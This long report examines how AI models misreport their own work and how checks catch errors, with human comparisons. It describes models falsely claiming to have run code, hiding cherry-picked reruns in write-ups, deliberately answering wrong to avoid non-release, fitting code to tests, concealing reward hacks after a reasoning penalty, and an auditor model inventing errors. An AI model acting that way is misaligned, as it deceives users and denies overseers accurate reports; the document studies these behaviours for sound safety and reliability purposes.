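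The researchers searched the responses of eight model configurations for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result, and found 26 suspicious responses. Two automated judges then separated claims of a finished run from plans, hedged statements and hand calculations. The judges agreed on 25 of the 26, and the researchers treated the other as honest. The judges classed ten responses as fabricated, and two scientists confirmed all ten after checking each one alongside the program and its real output.

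Eight of the ten came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a specialised model that solved almost none of the problems when it had to write code. The other two came from Qwen 3.6 27B, a mid-sized open model. The search found none in the leading models.

Each configuration answered each problem three times in each mode, for a total of about 21,000 responses. Ten fabrications would be about one in 2,000, but that is a lower bound because the search could find only certain kinds of wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. Ran and colleagues present the audit as proof that the behaviour occurs and can recur, since two of the fabrications appeared identically in two separate runs. They do not present it as an estimate of how common the behaviour is.

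Leading models did misreport their methods in a milder way. One problem, about how pollution spreads on an overcast night, required a set of coefficients known as Turner's. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, stated that it had used Turner's coefficients, but its program used a different set, Briggs's. The model may have confused the two, which would make this a slip or a misconception rather than a confabulation. Ran and colleagues could detect the mismatch because they had the program, but a reader who saw only the explanation would have believed that the model had followed the instruction.

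### Misleading reports made of true sentences

A report can also mislead without any false statement. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable's made practically no difference. Both models' write-ups implied success.

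When both models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and both average 50 with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs with the new method will score about 51.5 on average. A reader who hears only about that run will think the method works, though seeing all ten scores would show that it was luck.

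Both models noted in their reasoning that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also described their techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

Similarly, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, SDPO, which it had probably seen in its training data. It never mentioned the method, even though it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO".

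Owen and Bye concede that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so someone who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong. This differs from confabulation because the models left out facts they had rather than inventing any. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or just incoherent. Confusion can't easily explain the reruns, given what the models wrote at the time. It better explains the omissions, because an agent may know that it is rerunning an experiment to get a good score and later write a conventional summary without deciding to hide anything.

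### Rewarding the model for owning up

In the simulated trading firm, a model that lost as much by confessing as by being caught had no reason to confess. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models that removes the penalty for confessing. After the model answers, it receives a prompt for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model must list the instructions the answer should have followed, judge whether the answer followed each one, and name any uncertainties. A second model grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps whatever it gained by cheating and earns a reward for the admission.

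*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should learn to confess truthfully even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. Now suppose a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. An honest confession is easy to prove, because the model can point to the line of code it used to cheat. If the grader accepts it 90% of the time, training will favour the honest confession.

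The researchers tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. One user asked for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader became less accurate at spotting failures. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

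OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of misbehaviour it hid depends on how often it misbehaved. A rate of 4.4% would mean it hid about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved half the time, but 44% if it misbehaved 10% of the time.

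Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. They found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but made it more likely to report failing an instruction when it had behaved badly. Before training, it had often reported being unsure in those cases.

In almost all the remaining misses, the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its own mistake. Confession training is therefore better suited to made-up facts when the model has some internal sign that it is guessing. Such a model can invent a birthday and then confess that it had no basis for the date, but a model that wrongly treats the date as a memory will report that it answered correctly. The grader may accept that report too, since it has no answer key and rewards a confession for being well supported.

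It may not help much with reasons either. On one test, the model read in its prompt that OpenAI would not release it if it scored above 50%, and it deliberately gave wrong answers. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

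In principle, a confessing model has better evidence about its reasons than an outside reader does, because it still has access to the internal activity that produced its answer, including anything it never put into words. Barak and colleagues raise this possibility but have not yet measured how much it helps. Monitors trying to detect the influence of a hint or bias often did worse when they read the confession than when they read the model's written reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. A confession also covers only what the model is asked about, so it can miss unexpected problems that written reasoning could reveal.

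### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Written reasoning revealed the reruns in Epoch's test, but it can reveal such things only if training has not taught the model to leave them out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

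Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start.

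The penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less often. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The run where the grader could see the reasoning was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

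Google and OpenAI both graded what a model wrote about its own conduct, with opposite results. OpenAI's method rewarded admissions, while Google accidentally penalised them. Google's model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. The grader could not reliably distinguish between the two, so it rewarded the model for leaving shortcuts unmentioned as well as for avoiding them. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

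### Checking the work instead of the report

Checking what a model says about its work can thus give a very different result from checking the work itself. Checking the work requires a record that the model did not write as part of its report.

| What the model reports | What to check |
|---|---|
| "I ran the program and it returned 17." | The computer's log of commands and outputs |
| "I used Turner's coefficients." | The program |
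| "The new method scored 51.5." | The scores from every run, including the ones the report leaves out |
| "I carried the one." | The model's internal activity |

A company that runs coding agents can keep the first three kinds of record automatically. It can then reject any claim to have run a test that isn't in the log, whether the model was lying, confabulating or confused. The log won't show which, but a user who only wants to know whether the test was run doesn't need that information.

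Reasons are much harder to check. The researchers needed access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals to find out that it added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, because no ordinary log would have shown this. An outsider can sometimes test a stated reason by changing the input, as in the hiring example, but this would not show that the model's explanation about carrying the one was false. Changing 59 to 58 would change the answer to 94 whether the model used parallel paths or the school method.

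## When does checking make a model's output dependable?

Checking makes a model's output dependable when the check catches most of the errors the model makes and someone runs it before relying on the answer. The best checks compare the output with something the model did not write, such as a court's records or the result of running a program. Only rereading the text usually catches far fewer errors, and a model that does the rereading may make errors of its own.

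All of these are filtering checks, though developers can also use many of them as rewards in training.

### How many errors get through?

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, *d* the share of wrong answers the check catches, and *f* the share of right answers it rejects by mistake. If users see only the answers that pass, the share of those that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

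The numerator counts the wrong answers that pass the check, and the denominator counts all the answers that pass. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the check rejects 5% of the right answers.

| Errors caught (*d*) | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that pass | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
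| 5% | 190 | 760 | 20% |

The last row shows a useless check. It rejects wrong answers no more often than right ones, so the error rate stays at 20%.

False alarms raise the error rate less than missed errors do. If the check in the first row rejected half of the right answers instead of 5%, only 4.8% of the answers that passed would be wrong, but users would lose 400 right answers. False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. If the model got only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same check would flag 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones, and users might start ignoring the flags because most flagged answers were right.

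*d* is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on which errors the model makes. Suppose 120 of the 200 wrong answers are misconceptions that the model and the checker both learned from the same websites, and the other 80 are guesses. If the checker catches none of the misconceptions and 90% of the guesses, it catches 72 of the 200 errors, so *d* is 36% and 14.4% of the answers that pass are wrong. A developer who had tested the checker only on guesses would have expected 2.6%.

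Adding another checker helps only if it catches errors the others miss. If two checkers each catch half the errors, together they miss a quarter of them when their misses are unrelated, but half when they miss the same ones.

### What a pass guarantees

The table ranks six kinds of check from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
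| Formal proof | The theorem, as written, follows from the axioms | The theorem may not be the one people meant |
| Running the code | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Its results on other inputs |
| Looking up the cited source | The source exists and, if the checker reads it, supports the claim | The source itself |
| A second model | The second model found no fault | Errors that both models make or that the second one overlooks |
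| The model's own second look | The model still accepts its answer | Anything the model has wrong |
| A human reader | The answer looked right to that person | Plausible errors outside the reader's knowledge |

Human readers are the weakest check only if they just read the output. A person who opens the source or runs the program is using one of the stronger checks.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

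Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules. In 2026, OpenAI used AI to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes how the company's software then translated the disproof into Lean.

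Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the question Erdős asked. Suppose the person writing the formal statement had forgotten to require that the points be different. A proof could then put 50 points in one spot and 50 in another spot one unit away, which makes 2,500 pairs at the right distance. Lean would accept this trivial proof, and Erdős's question would still be open. Naskrecki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to look for this gap between what a formal proof certifies and what people think it certifies.

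Somebody therefore has to read the formal statements, which takes time when there are many proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

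Papers can also make claims that the accompanying formal proof doesn't cover. OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere, comes with a Lean proof of one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

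One remedy is to publish the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it, so that many people can inspect it. Rute (2025) recommends this to the Lean community but warns that the published statement could also be wrong.

The kernel can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem. Anthropic's real formal proof runs to 13 million lines. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Formal proof is still the strongest check available, but it can't be used for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as a person's birthday, because those answers can't be derived from axioms.

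### Running the code

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs somebody tries. A calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass any test on dates from 1901 to 2099, then fail in 2100, which is not a leap year. Models can also write code to fit the tests, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did when it added special cases for altered answers. Fitting code to the tests is much harder when they use inputs the model has not seen.

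Even in mathematics, checking a solution by running a program can be unreliable. Solving some open problems means finding a concrete object, such as a graph with a certain property, that a computer can check with little computation. Epoch AI found that such checks accepted some wrong solutions and rejected some right ones, so its benchmark of Erdős problems requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

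### Looking up the source

A lookup is very good at catching sources that do not exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added some mistakes that models had made when summarising cases. They asked models to find the errors. GPT-5 caught 82.8% with access to legal databases and web search, and 63.1% without tools. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives some of GPT-5's rates with tools for each type of error, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give the rest.

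| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The citation misstates what the court decided | 84.0% |
| The quotation has a word or two changed | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers largely because the official ones are often available only in commercial databases. The free database also lacked 129 of the genuine citations in the test, which caused false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 24% of these citations as errors, while a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged 66%. In total, GPT-5 raised about 91 false alarms for every 83 errors it caught. A few of the alarms counted as false were correct, because GPT-5 found more than ten typos that the original human authors had missed.

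Confirming that a source supports a claim is harder than confirming that the source exists. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on court opinions and legal briefs, and they caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught only 37% to 61% in the court opinions, because they accepted any page on roughly the right topic. When told to check the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. HalluHard found the same weakness in models' own answers. Web search removed most bad references but left many claims that the cited source did not support.

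A model's output still needs checking when the model has a search tool, because it can misread what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### A second model as the checker

A second model is only as good a checker as the evidence it has. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted which of six ratings the website PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. From memory, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, but giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90. Those articles explain the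 ratings the models had to predict, so the models were in effect looking up the answers.

A checker can also confabulate. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. Given papers one at a time or in small batches, it found 21 of 36 errors and was better at spotting absurd phrases than reversed claims. In a larger run of 48 papers, it found 4 of 144 errors.

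The output from the larger run contained no report of any trouble. The model returned neat tables of errors that were not in the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and the supposed original wording. It apparently inferred what kind of answer the researchers expected and made up examples to match.

The amount of work may not have caused this. The model received the 48 papers in batches of eight, only one more than in an earlier batch where it had found 15 of 21 errors. It also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. They tested one model and scored one run at each size. Whatever the cause, a reader could not have told the invented findings from the real ones using the tables alone, but a simple program could have done so by searching each paper for the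 phrase the model claimed to have found there.

### Missing facts and unsupported ones

Models seem to notice a missing fact more readily than an unsupported one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added a made-up detail to school maths problems that lacked the information needed to answer them. Told that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars because the problem gave no financial information. Told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

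The original problem supported neither detail. Four open models with 2 to 26 billion weights were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to object when they could use the detail in a calculation. Madiraju concludes that models check whether they have enough information to produce an answer more than whether that information is valid.

The main experiment does not quite show that models overlook falsehoods, because the price was unsupported rather than false, and a person who poses a maths problem can make up a price. A smaller experiment on one model is better evidence. Madiraju either deleted a number from the later part of a worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. The model reached the right answer 98% of the time when the number was missing but only 35% of the time when it was wrong, although it could have checked the number against the problem.

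The pattern changed when the models judged someone else's solution. They passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a step. Passing such a solution is sometimes reasonable, because a reader can fill in an obvious step. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of intact ones. By the formula above, a judge that caught 29% of errors and wrongly rejected 2% of right answers would lower a 20% error rate only to about 15%.

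Prompting did not fix the problem either. When Madiraju told the smallest model to decide whether to answer, ask or reject before replying, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest check is to ask the model about its own answer. Several of the methods described earlier, including P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) found that small models from four open families (OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

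This reversal probably depends on the models and the questions. Mason and Anand used many questions designed to provoke inventions, such as questions about a made-up syndrome, and other researchers have found stated confidence useful in other models. Anyone who plans to distrust a model's most confident answers should first test whether the reversal holds on questions like the ones their users ask.

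Mason and Anand also argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell a well-founded answer from a plausible invention. Their example is a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. If the model's behaviour depends only on the wording of the question, it will be the same in both cases. To be 90% reliable in both, the model would have to give the right conclusion at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

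This proof assumes the model stays the same whether or not the study exists. But if the study exists, the model may have been trained on text about it, so its answer can depend on whether the study is real. The model can also search for the study.

A second proof allows for that but assumes the supervisor lacks the resources to verify the answer. The supervisor sees the same plausible text whether or not the study exists and gives it the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to answer in one case and decline in the other. Adding more judges does not help if each one sees only what the judge before it passed on.

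Both results follow from their assumptions, but those assumptions exclude most good checks. For example, they rule out a supervisor who looks up the study, sees the probabilities the model assigned to each word, or sends doubtful answers to a second judge who can examine the original evidence. The argument is therefore best read as a reason to give checkers more evidence than the text alone.

### Which answers to check first

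A company that can verify only some answers has to choose which ones. Mason and Anand compared ways of choosing on 200 questions, half of which had no answer. Without checking, four small models were right 75.8% of the time, counting a refusal as right when the question had no answer. The table shows how their accuracy improved when software picked some answers for verification and replaced the invented answers it found with refusals.

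| Share of answers checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by word-level uncertainty | Uncertainty, plus looking up citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Picking 30% of the answers at random would find, on average, about 30% of the errors. The best method in the table removed about 66% of them, raising accuracy by 16 points out of a possible 24.2. Even answer length helped identify errors, because the models' confabulations tended to be wordy.

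Word-level uncertainty measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. It worked well in general but failed on citations, because the models were more certain when they invented citations than when they gave real ones. It therefore flagged the real citations for checking, which is why the last column uses a lookup for all citations instead. Mason and Anand warn that a company would have to recalibrate the method on its own questions, because unanswerable questions would rarely make up half of what real users ask.

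### People who do not check

Many products leave the checking to the user. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. If users look up a third of the answers, a lookup that catches 90% of the errors in those answers catches 30% of all errors. With the numbers from the first table, about 15% of the answers they accept will be wrong, compared with 2.6% if they looked up every answer.

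In a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about two-thirds of the chatbot users had noticed a hallucination. More than half of those said they recognized it by its poor content. People who rely on this sign will miss many confabulations, such as a wrong birthday in a well-written paragraph.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers know that an opponent or a judge may look up any case they cite, but some still file citations that a chatbot made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. The database had 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

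New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of this year to 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he does not consider the total very large.

In each of these cases a later check found the problem, but too late to help the person who had filed the document. The threat of a penalty applied to the filer, not the model, so it could improve the citations only by making the filer look them up before filing.

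The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. They had sought confirmation from ChatGPT, the source of the error. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

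People who are caught do not always start checking, either. In June 2026, the blogger Mike Masnick reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. *Bryan Garner on Words* recounts that in July a federal appeals court rebuked a lawyer who had filed a correction only after judges asked about the citations at the hearing.

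Looking up citations earlier would prevent most citation errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, write legal documents, 6.57% of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not match their references. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 such citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one bad one. A lookup that caught 97% of the bad citations would reduce that chance to about 4%.

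Checks after filing are also less certain to catch errors than the penalties suggest. Sobel, Liu and Park studied millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that about 6% of citations were defective throughout, including before chatbots existed, with no spike in recent years (Legal Theory Blog, *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations*, 2026). Many defective citations still lead readers to the right case, and courts evidently let many pass. If a filer relies on someone else to catch a mistake, it may therefore go unnoticed, or the opponent may find it.

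The earlier check is hardest for people without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues point out that they are the group most likely to draft with a language model and least likely to have access to the commercial databases. The free American databases have gaps, but Canada has a free national database of court decisions, and a Canadian tribunal quoted by Liu and colleagues said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

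## How truthful are people when they are tested and checked?

When people can lie for money without being caught, roughly half of them tell the truth, and many of the others claim less money than they could. When wrong answers cost them money, people hold back many of the answers they would have got wrong. Warning people about a check also seems to make them more truthful, though the evidence for this is weaker. But people claim to know of things that don't exist and give false reasons for their own choices, often without meaning to deceive.

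### Familiar with things that do not exist

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus tests how readily healthy people claim knowledge they can't have by asking them to rate their familiarity with a list of people, places and things, some of them fictitious. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) uses this method to measure how far people exaggerate what they know. In *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique* (Paulhus and Harms, 2004), a fifth of the items do not exist.

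Suppose a list has 120 real items and 30 invented ones. Ann says she knows 90 of the real items and 6 of the invented ones, or 75% and 20%. Ben says he knows 108 and 18, or 90% and 60%. Ben looks better informed if we count only the real items, but Ann is better at telling real from invented, since her two percentages are 55 points apart and his are 30. The Paulhus Lab draws the same distinction with ratings on a five-point scale, using one index for knowledge and another for the general tendency to claim familiarity.

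Knowing a subject can make over-claiming worse. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes five studies by Stav Atir and colleagues with 570 participants. People who knew more about finance, biology, philosophy or literature were more likely to say they recognised invented terms from that field, even after the researchers allowed for general confidence. In the fourth study, the researchers warned some participants that the list included invented terms, but those who saw themselves as experts still over-claimed more than others. Language models make a similar mistake when they recognise a researcher's name and invent a paper by that person.

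Psychologists disagree about whether over-claiming is dishonest. *Openness to reporting experiences that we never had* found no link between over-claiming and Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that covers sincerity and fairness. Over-claiming was linked to higher Openness, which includes curiosity about ideas and art, and more weakly to more years of education. Someone who has read widely may honestly feel they have seen an invented name before. Rating a name as familiar is a milder error than stating a false fact about it, so the technique measures something that can lead to confabulation, not confabulation itself.

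### Reasons that cannot be right

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

The shoppers' reason may have been incomplete rather than invented, since the last pair they handled may really have felt best to them. An experiment published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005 gives clearer evidence of invented reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps.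 Some of the reasons they gave could not have been the real ones, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had actually chosen wore none.

The effect, called choice blindness, has also appeared in experiments with jam and political opinions. It resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one, because in both cases the speaker gives a plausible reason for a result that came about in another way. But the people in the experiment had been misled about what they chose, so their mistake is easier to excuse.

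### Paying people to be accurate

The nearest human counterpart of an open rubric comes from two experiments at the University of Haifa. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) asked 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions, such as who the first emperor of Rome was. About half of the students had to recall the answers, and the rest chose from five options.

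The students took the test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and state how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could leave questions blank at no cost. A right answer earned one shekel, worth about 50 US cents. A wrong answer cost one group one shekel and the other group ten. By the formula *L*/(1 + *L*), the first group should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure, and the second only when they were more than 91% sure.

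When the students had to answer every question, they got 46.7% right by recall and 63.5% right by multiple choice. The table shows their results when they could leave blanks. The last column is a rough calculation from the averages, with the stated penalty applied to all 60 questions.

| Test | Cost of an error | Answers given that were right | Share of all questions answered correctly | Approximate net score |
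|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 76.4% | 38.0% | 16 |
| Recall | 10 | 88.1% | 38.5% | −8 |
| Multiple choice | 1 | 84.4% | 47.3% | 23 |
| Multiple choice | 10 | 91.1% | 43.6% | 1 |

The option to leave blanks helped a great deal. If the recall students had answered every question with a penalty of 10, they would have scored about −290. But even with the option, they would have scored slightly higher on average by handing in a blank sheet.

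The students who faced the larger penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty itself raised the accuracy of the answers given from 81.4% to 88.7%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 10 to about 5 per 100 questions, and the students gave up roughly one right answer for each error they avoided. This is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is ten times the reward for a right answer.

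The researchers estimated each student's confidence threshold by finding the cut-off that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. The average threshold was 61% with a penalty of 1 and 84% with a penalty of 10. The students were therefore a little too cautious with the smaller penalty and not cautious enough with the larger one, but their thresholds rose more than half as much as they should have. A simple cut-off explained 92% of their decisions.

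The larger penalty was probably less effective than it could have been because the students did not have to pay any losses, so anyone who expected to finish below zero had nothing more to lose by guessing. On the other hand, the students had already rated their confidence in every answer, which may have made them more selective. When Koriat and Goldsmith varied the order in a second experiment, students who took the forced test first used a threshold of 75% instead of 56%, although the difference was clear only for trick questions.

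Penalties changed what the students reported, not what they knew. Only about 1% of the answers differed between the two rounds.

### Confidently wrong about Canberra

Leaving questions blank helps only if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In the second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with trick questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. A right answer again earned one shekel, and a wrong answer lost one.

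| | Ordinary questions | Trick questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Right when forced to answer | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Right among answers given freely | 75.0% | 21.0% |

The students used about the same threshold for both kinds of question, but on the trick questions, leaving blanks barely helped and they lost money on average. They could not tell that their answers to these questions were wrong, and a language model that has learned a misconception has the same problem. Difficulty alone does not explain the result. On a set of ordinary questions that Koriat and Goldsmith also put together, accuracy rose from 11.2% when students were forced to answer to 63.0% when they could leave blanks.

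People also differ in how well they judge their own memories. In *Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy* (Sahakyan and Kelley, 2003), younger and older adults both became more accurate when they could withhold answers, but the older adults withheld more correct ones because their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) point out that outside the laboratory, people can give a less precise answer instead of choosing between an exact one and silence. Someone unsure of a colleague's birthday can say it is some time in autumn, which is useful and probably true. Tests that accept only an exact answer or a blank don't allow this.

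### Negative marking in exams

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers usually apply a much smaller penalty, so leaving blanks can be a mistake. Suppose each wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, and two equally knowledgeable students each have 20 questions where they are 40% sure of each answer. The student who answers them all can expect 8 right and 12 wrong, for a gain of 8 − 3 = 5 marks, while the student who leaves them blank gains nothing.

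Negative marking can therefore reward boldness as well as knowledge. Katherine Baldiga found in 2014 that when wrong answers were penalised, women skipped more practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, than men with the same knowledge. The SAT dropped its penalty in 2016. Koriat and Goldsmith (1998) ask whether the ability to judge one's own knowledge should count towards an exam score. There is a good case that it should in a medical exam, because a doctor who doesn't know the limits of their knowledge is dangerous.

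Researchers also disagree about how to measure this ability. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that signal detection theory, which Paulhus uses to measure over-claiming, does not suit tests in which people can skip questions. *No Special K!* (2007) defends the theory, using SAT questions with penalties of either a quarter of a point or four points for a wrong answer. With these penalties, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 20% or 80%, respectively.

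### Rolling a die in private

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the right answers, so the students had nothing to gain by lying. To study lying, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had students in Zurich roll a die in private in *Lies in disguise*. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students typed in their result, and nobody could check it.

The researchers could not tell whether any individual had lied, but they knew what a group of honest people would report. One roll in six, or 16.7%, should pay nothing. If only 39% of people would honestly report a roll that pays nothing, the share of zeros falls to 39% of 16.7%, or 6.5%. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used this reasoning to estimate that 39% of first-time participants were fully honest. About 20% claimed the maximum whatever they rolled, and about another 20% clearly lied but claimed less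 than the maximum.

Changing the conditions made little difference. Students lied slightly less when the money came from another participant, and slightly more when the researchers could not link reports to individuals at all. People who took part twice were less honest the second time.

Hundreds of similar experiments followed. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the best report paid $1 and the worst nothing, people would average 50 cents if they all told the truth and $1 if they all lied to get the most money. Participants averaged the equivalent of 62 cents. Raising the stakes as much as 500-fold, to $50, made almost no difference.

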